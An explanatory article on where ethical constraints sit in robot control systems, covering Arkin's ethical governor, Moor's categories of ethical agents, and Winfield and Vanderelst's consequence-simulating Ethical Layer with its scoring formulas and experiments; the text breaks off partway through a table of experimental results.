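# Ethical layers in robots: where ethical constraints sit in the control system and whether they are needed

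## How a robot decides what to do, and what an ethical layer is

An ethical layer is a component of a robot's control system that checks the robot's planned actions against ethical rules. It is separate from the robot controller, which carries out the robot's tasks. It can block an action, replace it with another, or require one that the controller did not propose. Some roboticists think machines that work among people need such a component. Others think most of what it would enforce is a matter of ordinary specification (a precise written statement of what a system must and must not do), safety design and testing. What an ethical layer can check, and how much time it has, depends on how the robot turns an instruction into movement.

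### From a goal to a movement

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes three levels of control, using the example of a robot that carries packages around an office building. At the top level, the controller holds a long-term goal, "Deliver package to room 221". At the middle level, it turns the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. At the lowest level, it turns each task into actions that the joints can carry out, such as raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist. The levels differ in abstraction and time scale, and together they make up the robot's decision stack.

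Stanford's course notes *Robot System Architectures* describe a very similar robot. The planning level decides the order of deliveries and when to recharge. The executive level splits each delivery into moving down the hallway, opening the door, entering, announcing the delivery and waiting for someone to take the package. If nobody does within a set time, it moves on and reports the failure to the planner. The behavioural level steers the wheels around obstacles, and it must also detect and report a locked door. Information therefore travels up the stack as well as down, and a goal that passed a check in the morning may lead to quite different movements by the afternoon.

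The three levels grew out of problems with simpler designs. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recounts that early mobile robots sensed, planned and acted in a fixed order. The world changed while they planned, and after a wrong turn a researcher had to run after the robot and press its emergency stop. Rodney Brooks's "subsumption" design of 1986 dropped plans and linked sensors to motors through many simple behaviours. It was fast, but it had no good way to pursue a distant goal. At least three groups then independently combined a fast controller, a slow planner and a sequencer between them. Gat explains the division by what each part stores. The controller works almost entirely from current sensor readings, the sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the planner makes predictions about the future. Prediction is slow, so the robot may switch behaviour several times before the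 planner returns an answer. An ethical check also takes longer the further ahead it has to predict.

Vanderelst and Winfield claim only that most controllers fit this model. Behaviour-based controllers like Brooks's typically have just the action level, and according to the Stanford notes, the boundaries between levels are not clear-cut in practice.

Robots that learn their behaviour from data often break tasks into smaller steps in the same way. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a pair of models. Given the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", an orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and issues instructions such as packing the rain jacket. An action model breaks each instruction into segments of a few seconds, and sometimes into single motions such as closing the gripper. In the team's own tests on long tasks,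 the action model alone made at most 44 percent progress, while the pair often came near 80 percent. Google DeepMind has since moved on to version 2, which keeps the division according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, and to version 2.5, which Parada (2026) announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

Other recent designs divide the levels differently. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) has high-, medium- and low-level planners and leaves collision avoidance to the lowest. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) has two policies, one to pick the current subtask and one to work out how to perform it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a single model can also perform all these functions, in which case there may be no clear boundary between levels where a checker could be attached.

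### Where a constraint can act

Suppose someone is standing behind the door of room 221. A check on goals would evaluate the consequences of delivering the package there at all. It could reject the errand because the contents are dangerous to the recipient, with plenty of time to spare, but it would have no information about the person behind the door. A check on plans examines the list of tasks, and might reject a route through a room where patients are asleep or require a knock before the door opens. A check on single actions can catch the arm as it is about to push the door into somebody, but by then little time is left, and a joint command doesn't include the reason for entering the room.

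To address this loss of context, Vanderelst and Winfield judge each goal by the actions it would lead to. Their layer can contain a model of the robot controller, which translates the goal into tasks and the tasks into movements before the robot moves. If the forecast shows that the door would hit a person, the robot can warn that person first.

Constraints can also work without a separate check. Designers can build them into the planner by heavily penalizing routes that pass close to people or by leaving the sleeping ward off the map. The forbidden route then never becomes a candidate action (one under consideration but not yet carried out), so there is nothing to veto. Other constraints are in the hardware. An emergency stop that cuts the power works whatever the program is doing, and so does an arm motor too weak to injure anyone. But these constraints don't adjust to the situation, so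 a weak motor limits the arm just as much when it is pulling someone out of danger.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A weak arm makes a robot safer, but few people would say the robot reasons about ethics. The usual terms for this difference come from the philosopher James Moor, who in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorted machines as follows.

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
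- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn of the ground or of a collision, and cash machines that pay out the right amount and cap daily withdrawals.
- An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about its situation and works out what to do, even where principles conflict. Here Moor had to go to fiction, to Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
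- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

A machine can be more than one kind of ethical agent. Moor drew the distinction that matters most to robotics by saying that an explicit agent acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. He thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones would not be enough.

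The distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents can be hard to apply. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield counted a blunt plastic airline knife as an implicit agent, along with any robot that stops when a person walks in front of it. He argued that his own "Asimovian" robot was an explicit agent because it simulates the consequences of its next possible actions and applies safety and ethical rules to the results. But he called it an ethical zombie, granting that its rules were hard-coded and that it could not justify its choices afterwards.

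Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would probably not accept that label. They object that Moor's scheme depends on the internal logic of machines, which is often too opaque for a regulator to inspect, and that it leaves "ethical" undefined. They take the word to mean a concrete set of expectations that people have of the machine, and they distinguish implicit from explicit agents by what the machine is able to do. An implicit agent lacks the ability to violate the expectations, so any violation is evidence of a defect. For example, a toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned. An explicit agent sorts its options by ethical status and tends to act accordingly, but nobody can guarantee that it always will.

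Their example is a robotic floor cleaner whose maker cannot promise that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. If the cleaner is sold as an implicit agent, it needs supervision, and its developers or the parents are to blame for an accident. A cleaner that predicts the consequences of its moves and generally avoids such accidents would be an explicit agent. If it did push a toddler, one could ask whether it had a good excuse. If the maker could enumerate every environment and every computation and show that the push never occurs, the cleaner would be implicit again. Verifying an implicit agent means showing that certain behaviours never happen, while verifying an explicit one only means showing that it always takes certain considerations into account when deciding.

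They also give a formal version. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the machine at some moment. Let $G_\beta$ be the actions that people's expectations permit, $G_\alpha$ those that the machine (in practice, its developer) treats as permitted, and $C$ those that would count as a malfunction. No malfunction is permissible, so $C \cap G_\beta = \emptyset$. The machine is implicitly ethical if three things hold:

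- $G_\alpha \subseteq G_\beta$, so it treats nothing wrong as permitted;
- $A \setminus G_\alpha = C$, so anything else it might do is a malfunction;
- all the actions in $G_\alpha$ are ethically equivalent by people's expectations, so it has no ethical distinctions left to draw.

An explicitly ethical machine must instead draw such distinctions correctly. If it permits one action, it must permit every action that is on a par with it according to people's expectations, and it must never put a permissible action on a par with an impermissible one. It must also be able to take at least one wrong action that would not be a malfunction, so $(A \setminus G_\beta) \setminus C \neq \emptyset$. No machine can be both an implicit and an explicit ethical agent in the same situation, because every wrong action of an implicit agent is a malfunction.

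The paper describes this definition as preliminary. The implicit half is stricter than it first appears. Everything outside $G_\alpha$ lies in $C$, and $C$ contains nothing permissible, so $G_\alpha$ and $G_\beta$ must coincide. A checker that also ruled out some harmless actions would not meet the definition, however safe it made the robot.

Under the definition, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class an unmanned vehicle fitted with Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a checker that allows or suppresses each action, as an *implicit* agent. They also class as implicit any machine that picks the highest value from a table of outcomes it has been given, and even one that infers the values itself, so long as the inference involves no autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with Winfield's claim for his robot, which scores predicted outcomes by a fixed formula.

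The two sides are answering different questions. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues ask whether the maker can answer for the machine's compliance, which is very important for liability. Winfield, like Moor, asks what happens inside the machine when it chooses. Moor's question is more useful for comparing control systems, because under the other question, proving that an explicit agent behaves well would make it an implicit one even though its code had not changed. Winfield's robot only just counts as an explicit agent in Moor's sense, because it represents harm to a person and uses that to choose its actions, but cannot question the formula.

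### Separate or built in, reasoning or not

Whether a robot's ethical constraints sit in their own component is independent of whether any part of the robot reasons about ethics while it runs, so all four combinations are possible.

| | No ethical reasoning at run time | Ethical reasoning at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate component | A monitor between controller and motors that blocks entry to any room on a fixed list | Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer, which predicts what each candidate action would do to a person and chooses by the result |
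| Built into the controller | A delivery robot whose map leaves out the rooms it must not enter | A route planner that weighs the risk to people in the corridor against the urgency of the delivery |

The monitor and the trimmed map in the left-hand column apply the same rule to keep the robot out of the same rooms, and neither involves any reasoning about why. A component can therefore be called an "ethical layer" even if it contains only fixed rules that its designers chose in advance.

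Gemini Robotics 1.5 comes close to the lower right-hand cell. Its developers list "thinking about safety before acting" among its safeguards, and they test the reasoning model on questions such as whether a robot would reduce the risk by telling a grandmother that a three-year-old has put one of her pills in his mouth. This reasoning is more about physical safety than ethics in general, and a good written answer does not show that a robot would act on it. The system also relies on low-level collision avoidance, which belongs in the left-hand column, so it occupies more than one cell, as real robots often do.

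### The case for a separate layer

Vanderelst and Winfield give five engineering reasons for putting the constraints in a component of their own.

1. *Standardisation.* Engineers can give the layer one structure across many robots, instead of inventing an ethical design for each controller.
2. *Fail-safe checking.* The layer examines behaviour just before the robot carries it out, so it can act as a last safeguard.
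3. *Verifiability.* Engineers can study the layer without studying the whole controller, and may be able to verify it formally, that is, to prove mathematically that it meets its specification.
4. *Adaptability.* One robot can carry several versions of the layer and switch between them, since a factory and a home may call for different rules and users may differ in what they prefer.
5. *Accountability.* The layer has access to all the data behind each intervention. It can use them to explain a choice to the people nearby, or to produce a report after a failure.

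All five are reasons to keep the layer separate, whether or not it does any ethical reasoning. A monitor with a fixed list of rooms could be standard across robots, be the last check before the motors, be proved correct, come in several versions and keep a log. The authors argue separately for ethical reasoning, because they expect robots with more freedom of action to need more capacity for moral judgement. Evidence from existing systems is needed to judge whether the five reasons hold up against ordinary specification and testing.

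Vanderelst and Winfield concede that designers could in principle spread the ethical functions through the modules of an existing controller instead of putting them in a separate layer. They add that animals most likely work this way, using the same machinery for ethical decisions as for all other decisions.

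## Blocking a forbidden action before it reaches the motors

The best-known separate ethical component is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology programmed for armed robots in 2009. The group placed it between the robot controller and the motors. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that this work is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The US Army Research Office funded the work, but Communications of the ACM said it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department meant to use the system.

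Arkin's group described the governor as a "bolt-on component". Engineers can add it to an existing robot without redesigning the controller, even if the robot has no planner and only reacts to its sensors. It is named after James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the engine running within set bounds. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner connect the design to a hypothesis that autonomous systems could eventually behave more humanely in war than soldiers do. They also expect it to be applicable in homes and hospitals.

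### From proposal to permission

The governor works through the same steps each time.

1. The controller proposes a response. If the response involves lethal force, the governor intercepts it.
2. An evidence generator takes the proposal, the sensor data and what is known about the mission, and turns them into logical assertions. These are statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted area". The generator recomputes them for every new proposal.
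3. A second process fetches the active constraints from two databases. Long-term memory holds prohibitions that come from the laws of war, and changing them requires a special "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the prohibitions and obligations in the rules of engagement for the current mission.
4. An interpreter checks the prohibitions against the assertions. If even one prohibition is true, the governor suppresses the response.
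5. If every prohibition is false, the interpreter checks the obligations. At least one must be true, or the governor suppresses the response.
6. A response that gets this far goes through a proportionality check, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the importance that a human has assigned to the objective. The check can modify the response or suppress it.
7. After a suppression, the governor tells the planner and the human operator which constraint was responsible, so that either of them can look for another course of action.

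Steps 4 and 5 make up the core of the algorithm. Let $E$ be the set of assertions, $F$ the active prohibitions and $O$ the active obligations, where each constraint comes out true or false given $E$. Then a response passes the two steps only if

$$\big(\forall f \in F:\ f(E)=\text{false}\big)\ \land\ \big(\exists o \in O:\ o(E)=\text{true}\big).$$

The governor therefore blocks any use of force that no rule requires, even if no rule forbids it. An obligation doesn't make the robot act, because the governor only checks actions the controller has already proposed. In the package robot, the same test would stop the arm from opening a door that no errand required, but it would never make the robot warn the person standing behind the door.

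The cultural-landmark prohibition is a good example of how a constraint works. Each constraint is a record with several fields, including its type, its legal origin, a description for human readers, a flag that switches it on or off, and a logical form. This one comes from the laws of war and protects cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical form joins two assertions:

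`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

"Discriminated" means that the perception system has identified the target with enough certainty. In the group's simulation, an unmanned aircraft comes across enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside the area where the mission rules allow force. The controller proposes to attack. The evidence generator marks the soldiers as an identified target, inside the permitted area and near a cultural landmark. This meets both conditions of the prohibition, so the governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations. The aircraft continues its mission, and the human commander receives the reason. Arkin and his colleagues based the scenario loosely on a real event.

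If the soldiers had been in an open field, the second assertion would have been false and the governor would have moved on to the other constraints. The prohibition would also have been false if the aircraft had not identified the soldiers, because AND needs both halves to be true. This is safe only because the algorithm checks identification first and never reaches the prohibitions without it. An engineer who copied the prohibition alone into a different checking layer would lose the protection for unidentified people near a cemetery.

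Dennis and Fisher count the governor as an *explicit* ethical system, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues do not. Both views have some merit. The governor represents ethical and legal considerations as data and uses them while the robot runs. But steps 4 and 5 only check whether fixed conditions hold, and the governor weighs considerations against each other only in the proportionality check, using values that humans have supplied.

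### What the simulations tested

The group ran its demonstrations in MissionLab, a simulation environment for autonomous robots. In the cemetery scenario, the governor withheld permission. In another scenario, an obligation applied and no prohibition did, so the governor permitted force after finding a way to use it that would spare a nearby hospital and an apartment building. This option still carried a risk of a civilian death, but the mission's settings allowed that risk, and "permitted" in this system means consistent with the constraints.

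These scenarios show that the program follows its algorithm from proposal to verdict. They don't measure how often it makes a missed violation (passing an action it should stop) or a false veto (stopping an action it should pass). In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin called the system a proof-of-concept prototype that the group did not intend to deploy. He said the group never claimed its design was the best one.

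The controller in the simulations also proposed force by default against every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop. Arkin's full architecture puts constraints inside the controller as well as in the governor that comes after it. A component called ethical behavioural control builds them into the controller's individual behaviours, which makes it more cautious. Arkin told Weng that the aim is to get the decision right before it reaches the governor. No simulation compared this constrained controller with and without the governor, so it isn't known from them how much the governor adds.

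Another component, the ethical adaptor, responds when an action the governor allowed turns out badly. It keeps a running number called "guilt", though Arkin and his colleagues say that the robot does not feel anything. After each use of force, the robot compares the actual harm of each type, $d_i$, with the governor's earlier estimate, $\hat d_i$. If $d_i - \hat d_i$ exceeds a threshold $t_i$, guilt goes up. Criticism from operators also raises it. As guilt rises, the adaptor removes more of the robot's options for using force, and above a set maximum it permits no lethal responses. Guilt cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. In one simulated mission, a single underestimate of harm raised guilt from zero to 57.75 out of 100, but the weights used to calculate this figure were arbitrary placeholders.

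### When the assertions are wrong

This logic depends on the assertions being true. The group made it "a major assumption" of the research that robots could accurately tell legitimate targets from other people, with a measure of uncertainty, even in the confusion of war. Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected robots to eventually do it better than humans because robots can carry more kinds of sensors, process data faster and combine views from many places. That argument is about future perception systems, and the governor does not improve perception. As Dennis and Fisher point out, the case studies supplied the correct information in advance as part of the scenario.

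If the aircraft's landmark data had omitted the cemetery, the proximity assertion would have been false, and so would the prohibition. The governor would then have checked whether an obligation applied, and it could have missed a violation even though the algorithm ran correctly. If the map had instead marked a warehouse as a temple, the governor would have wrongly vetoed the action.

The design has some protection against uncertain classifications. Perception attaches a certainty value to each classification, and the mission sets a threshold for each class. The robot cannot use force when the certainty is below the threshold, but it can move to get a better view. This doesn't help when perception assigns high certainty to a wrong classification, and if the controller and the governor use the same sensors, the same error can affect both.

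Dennis and Fisher found similar gaps in the other systems they surveyed, whose designers had used very simple methods to produce the evidence or had supplied it themselves. They propose dividing the work between several "evidential reasoners", each specialised in one ethical feature such as safety or privacy, and an arbiter that reasons over their outputs. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's logic separately from the accuracy of the evidence, but a proof about the arbiter would not establish whether somebody was standing behind the door. Some later governors replace true-or-false assertions with learned risk scores, which can also be wrong.

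Arkin's answer to the problem is to limit where the robot is used. He told Weng that the group did not try to encode all the laws of war. He said such a system should work only in high-intensity wars between states, and only in very specific situations where its performance is more predictable. He excluded counter-insurgency. This limit is sensible, but it also makes the governor's reliability depend partly on people using the robot only where its designers intended.

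### Matthias's objection

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the idea of an ethical governor and argues that the comparison with a steam engine is misleading and dangerous. His first point is that a steam engine's operator wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast is no use to anyone, whereas an army wants to win and an ethical governor stops its robot from doing things that might help. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form that Arkin proposed.

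This argument has some force, because the short-term constraints come from the military's own rules of engagement and each has an off switch designed to allow operator overrides. But "impossible" seems too strong. Factory workers have reasons to bypass the safety interlocks on their machines, yet interlocks can still work if somebody other than the worker controls them. The two-key permission for the laws of war is a step in that direction. Whether it would be enough depends on who holds the keys, since in an army both holders might well want to override the constraints.

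Matthias also objects that the metaphor presents morality as a feedback loop, which measures how far behaviour has strayed from a reference and corrects it. He thinks this leaves out conscience and dissent. The governor isn't strictly a feedback loop, since it checks a proposed action before the robot carries it out. The ethical adaptor is much closer to what he describes. His point about dissent applies to both. The governor, for example, has no mechanism for challenging the rules it uses to block orders.

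Finally, Matthias argues that the concept confuses laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. This is perhaps his best point, because the obligation that has to be true before the robot may use force comes from a military order, which isn't a moral reason. He also warns that experimental governors could end up regulating ethical questions on the battlefield ad hoc, without public scrutiny or democratic control. People can read the constraints, so an army could publish them for outsiders to examine, but the design doesn't require it to.

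Arkin's interview with Weng suggests where he might disagree with Matthias, though it is not a reply to him. Arkin defines an ethical robot as one that complies with human ethical and social norms, in some cases as set out in international, national or local law. By that standard, a machine that reliably followed the laws of war would be a substantial achievement, whether or not it had a conscience. Matthias would probably not accept this, because he objects to much more than the governor. *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, his interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), says that autonomous war robots would be justifiable only in an alternative universe.

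### A governor for patients and caregivers

The clash of interests largely disappears when the same architecture is used in healthcare. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, and their blank expressions can lead caregivers to misread them or treat them with less respect. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a governor for a robot that sits with a patient and caregiver and steps in when the dignity of either is threatened.

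In the healthcare version, the governor monitors the behaviour of the patient and the caregiver, and the robot does nothing until a rule fires. It therefore isn't strictly an ethical layer, even though its internal structure is nearly the same as the military version's. The military version only had to decide whether to set a permission variable to true. The healthcare version has to choose among several responses, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules and gave each rule a field that triggers a set of possible interventions. They wrote four prohibitions and two obligations.

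| Rule | Type | What triggers it | Example of a spoken response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for too long | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | Prohibition | The number of foul words exceeds a limit | As for yelling |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, except for sounds like "uh-huh" | As for yelling |
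| Withdrawal | Prohibition | The patient is silent for too long | "You are not speaking a lot today. Do you feel bad?" |
| Staying | Obligation | A pressure sensor finds the patient's seat empty for too long | "Could you come back and continue the session?" |
| Safety | Obligation | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or caregiver | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume $\alpha$ in the first few minutes. The rule fires if the volume then stays above $\alpha + \tau$ for longer than a set time. The designers planned to set the margin $\tau$ by experiment. A patient who arrived already shouting would raise $\alpha$, which would make the yelling harder to detect.

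When several rules fire at once, the governor follows an expert's ranking, which puts safety first, and picks at random between rules of equal rank. The robot speaks only one line at a time, from the highest-ranking rule, but it can add gestures from lower-ranking rules if the gestures don't need the same joints. If the problem continues after an intervention, the governor counts it as ineffective and doesn't repeat it.

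The governor still depends on perception, though less heavily. Arkin told Weng that the hard part is recognising when someone's dignity is being infringed. Shim and Arkin chose their six rules partly because a robot can detect the triggers systematically, so the governor measures volume, overlapping speech and weight on a chair, which are only rough signs of how two people are getting on. Parkinson's disease, for instance, can make the voice very soft, so a governor applying a rule about silence might treat a symptom as reluctance to talk.

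Shim and Arkin took the three anger rules largely from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, along with general advice on handling anger. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed an early version warned that the interventions should not blame patients and needed adjusting for people with Parkinson's. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and responses, then put the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed actors in four scenes covering angry outbursts, withdrawal, leaving the session and safety.

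The team showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour, according to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports that there were nine participants. They considered the safety intervention appropriate and essential, but reacted badly to the other three, in which the robot sounded judgmental, commanding and critical of the patient. They thought the robot should discreetly alert the caregiver and let the caregiver deal with the situation.

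The study had only nine participants, who watched acted scenes and were not patients and caregivers living through the situation, so it can't show whether the robot would improve a real relationship. But unlike the military simulations, it tested whether people thought the rules were the right ones. For three of the four scenes, participants objected to how the robot applied the rules, and they would still have disliked the result if the program had detected every outburst perfectly.

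The governor was meant only for the more extreme moments. The same project used an ethical adaptor for subtler ones. With the adaptor, the robot compares the patient's estimated shame with the caregiver's empathy and responds with body language when the two do not match. Pettinati and Arkin, in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, later developed a model that identifies problem states in the relationship as a whole and selects an intervention for each.

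### Testing the mission beforehand

A governor inspects each proposed action just before the robot carries it out, whereas researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) do most of the checking before an unmanned vessel leaves port. They write the ethical constraints into the mission definition, so no separate component has to judge the controller's output. Their Rational Behavior Model has three layers, which follow the chain of command on a naval ship. In the top layer, the mission is a finite state machine, a fixed list of phases with fixed rules for moving from one to the next.

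Human operators can test a mission exhaustively if it is divided into a few phases, each with a few possible outcomes. A simple survey mission might consist of transit, search and return, and each phase might end in success, failure or a timeout. That gives nine transitions, and an operator can check all nine against the rules before launch. The NPS researchers argue that this approach is more practical than highly abstract artificial intelligence and easier to repeat than constraints hard-wired into one robot. They also think it would suit scientific and commercial vessels.

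When the constraints are written into the mission plan, somebody has to think of each situation in advance. The number of transitions grows with every phase and every possible outcome, so the method works only while the mission is simple enough for people to check them all. A governor can evaluate a proposed action that nobody foresaw, if its constraints cover the case. Both approaches rely on correct perception. Operators can check the mission plan to confirm that a vessel will turn back whenever it detects a swimmer, but they can't learn from the plan how often the vessel will fail to detect one.

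## Simulating the consequences of each possible action

An ethical governor can only pass or suppress what the controller proposes, so it can't make a robot help anyone. But under the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second law requires it to obey human orders unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used these laws as a test case for robots that predict the effects of their actions, including doing nothing. The group did not expect the laws to suit real robots.

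### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a consequence engine, which simulates the robot and its surroundings. The engine starts from the current positions of the robot and everyone nearby, simulates each action the robot could take next, and scores the results for the robot and for the people. It then sends recommendations to the controller. The engine runs alongside the controller, outside the main control loop, so the robot can work normally without it.

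In one example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is close enough to intervene. The robot has four possible actions, and each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
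| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

The robot chooses its action by a simple rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right and causes a minor collision, because every other action ends with the human in the hole.

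The rule as written needs a tie-break. Suppose the human is standing still on the robot's right, in no danger of falling. Turning right would cause a collision, so the four actions are not equally safe for the human. The rule then allows any of the other three, including the one that takes the robot into the hole.

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and used a second e-puck to stand in for the human. The hole was virtual, and only the robot with the engine could detect it. The simulator ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time, so each half-second cycle could cover about 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 actions. The team generated these actions by laying a six-by-five grid of target points over the area around the hole and the robot's goal. They replaced the hand-assigned scores with a formula that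 drew the robot towards its goal and, more strongly, towards anyone in danger.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one proxy human headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it in every run and then carried on to its goal. With two proxy humans at equal distances from the hole, the robot saved at least one in about 58 percent of 33 runs and both in 9 percent. In one run where it saved neither, the engine favoured neither human, and the robot wavered between them until it was too late. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise, because small differences in position or timing sometimes made the engine detect danger to one human first. Committing to one at random would probably have saved more of them.

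### The four modules of the Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield developed the consequence engine into the Ethical Layer, which they divide into modules for generation, prediction, evaluation and interpretation.

The generation module adds candidate actions to those the controller proposes. Designers can use it to ensure that the robot always considers certain options. For example, a factory robot could always consider stopping a worker who is walking towards dangerous equipment, even if its controller only proposes ways to move pallets. Dennis and Fisher point out that the e-puck version covered its space of operation with a grid, while the later humanoid version evaluated only a sample of options. Sampling saves time, but the layer can't choose an action that isn't in the sample. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of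 cognition*, argue that a few options should be enough, because people seem to consider only two or three strategies at a time. This is weak support, since the same limit might explain why people overlook good options.

The prediction module predicts the consequences of each candidate action. It can do this by association, using stored or learned links between actions and outcomes, or by simulation, using models of the robot controller, the human and the world. A table listing the consequences of delivering a package to each room would be quick to use, but it wouldn't cover situations that nobody had entered. A simulation takes more computation but can handle new situations. It can combine known hazards in new ways, but if its world model doesn't include wet floors, it will never predict that somebody is about to slip on one. Vanderelst and Winfield's claim that simulation removes the need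 for an exhaustive analysis of hazards, because the robot models them as it goes, is therefore only partly true.

The evaluation module either scores each predicted outcome, so that the candidate actions can be ranked, or classifies it as admissible or inadmissible. It can then prohibit an action or force the controller to carry one out. It can also send its results back to the generation module. If every candidate is bad, the generator produces more, and it can use the predicted outcomes to make them more relevant. The package robot would generate its warning to the person behind the door this way, and the warning would go through prediction and evaluation like the other candidates. This feedback loop would be most useful for robots with too many possible actions to list. The experiments did not test it, because the generator followed the same procedure in every cycle.

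The interpretation module would explain the robot's choice to an untrained user, for instance by telling a woman that the robot kept her out of room 221 because the room was dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield did not build this module for their experiments, but the layer did record its internal state. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later extended the layer in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They added a planner, which can come up with ways to help people, and a recorder, which logs decisions for later inspection like an aircraft's black box.

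### Scoring the outcomes

The experiments used two small humanoid robots, both NAOs. One had the Ethical Layer and the other stood in for a human. Two tables marked places A and B, and the experimenters designated one of them as dangerous. About once a second, the layer used the direction of the proxy human's gaze to infer which table the proxy was heading for. The layer then considered up to five targets for the ethical robot: A, B and three points along the proxy's predicted path.

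For each candidate $i$, the layer predicts where the robot ($e$) and the human ($h$) will end up. It measures the distance $d_{i,j}$ in metres from each final position to the dangerous place, where $j$ is either $e$ or $h$, and converts it into a safety score:

$$q_{i,j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(d_{i,j}-t)}}$$

With $\beta=10$ and $t=0.25$, which the designers chose arbitrarily, the score is 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. The layer then combines the two scores:

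$$q_i=\begin{cases}q_{i,e}+q_{i,h} & \text{if there is no order and } q_{i,h}>0.75\\ q_{i,h} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the highest and lowest totals differ by more than 0.2, the layer makes the robot carry out the candidate with the highest total. Otherwise it leaves the controller alone.

This formula ranks Asimov's laws. It always counts the human's safety, but counts the robot's own safety only if the human has given no order and will end up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger, the distance at which the score passes 0.75.

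Suppose the human is walking to A, which is dangerous, and the robot is on its way to B, two metres from A. If the robot continues to B, the human reaches A. If the robot moves into the human's path, both stop half a metre apart, with the human one metre from A and the robot half a metre from A. If the robot goes to A, it gets there first and the human stops half a metre away. These illustrative distances give the following scores.

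| Candidate | Human's score | Robot's score | Total, no order | Total, robot ordered to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to B | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Step into the human's path | 0.999 | 0.924 | 1.924 | 0.999 |
| Go to A | 0.924 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.924 |

The robot steps into the human's path. Going to A would also protect the human, but it would put the robot in danger. If the human has ordered the robot to go to B, the robot's own safety no longer counts. Stepping into the path still scores highest, so the robot disobeys the order.

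The ordering is not strict. Once the human's score is above 0.75, the layer adds the two scores, so the robot can trade some of the human's safety for its own. It would prefer an outcome where the human stops 40 centimetres from the danger and the robot is well clear (0.818 + 1.000 = 1.818) to one where the human stops a metre away and the robot is 25 centimetres away (0.999 + 0.500 = 1.499). This is acceptable only if 40 centimetres is a safe distance.

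### Four experiments and an unexpected result

All four experiments used the same code. The experimenters changed only the robots' starting targets, which place was dangerous, and whether the human gave an order. They published the paths from five trials of each experiment.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | The robot is heading for B, which is dangerous. The human stands still and gives no order. | Went to A instead |
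| 2. Obedience | As in 1, but the human orders the robot to go to B. | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | The human walks towards A, which is dangerous. The robot is heading for B. | Stopped the human, then went to B |
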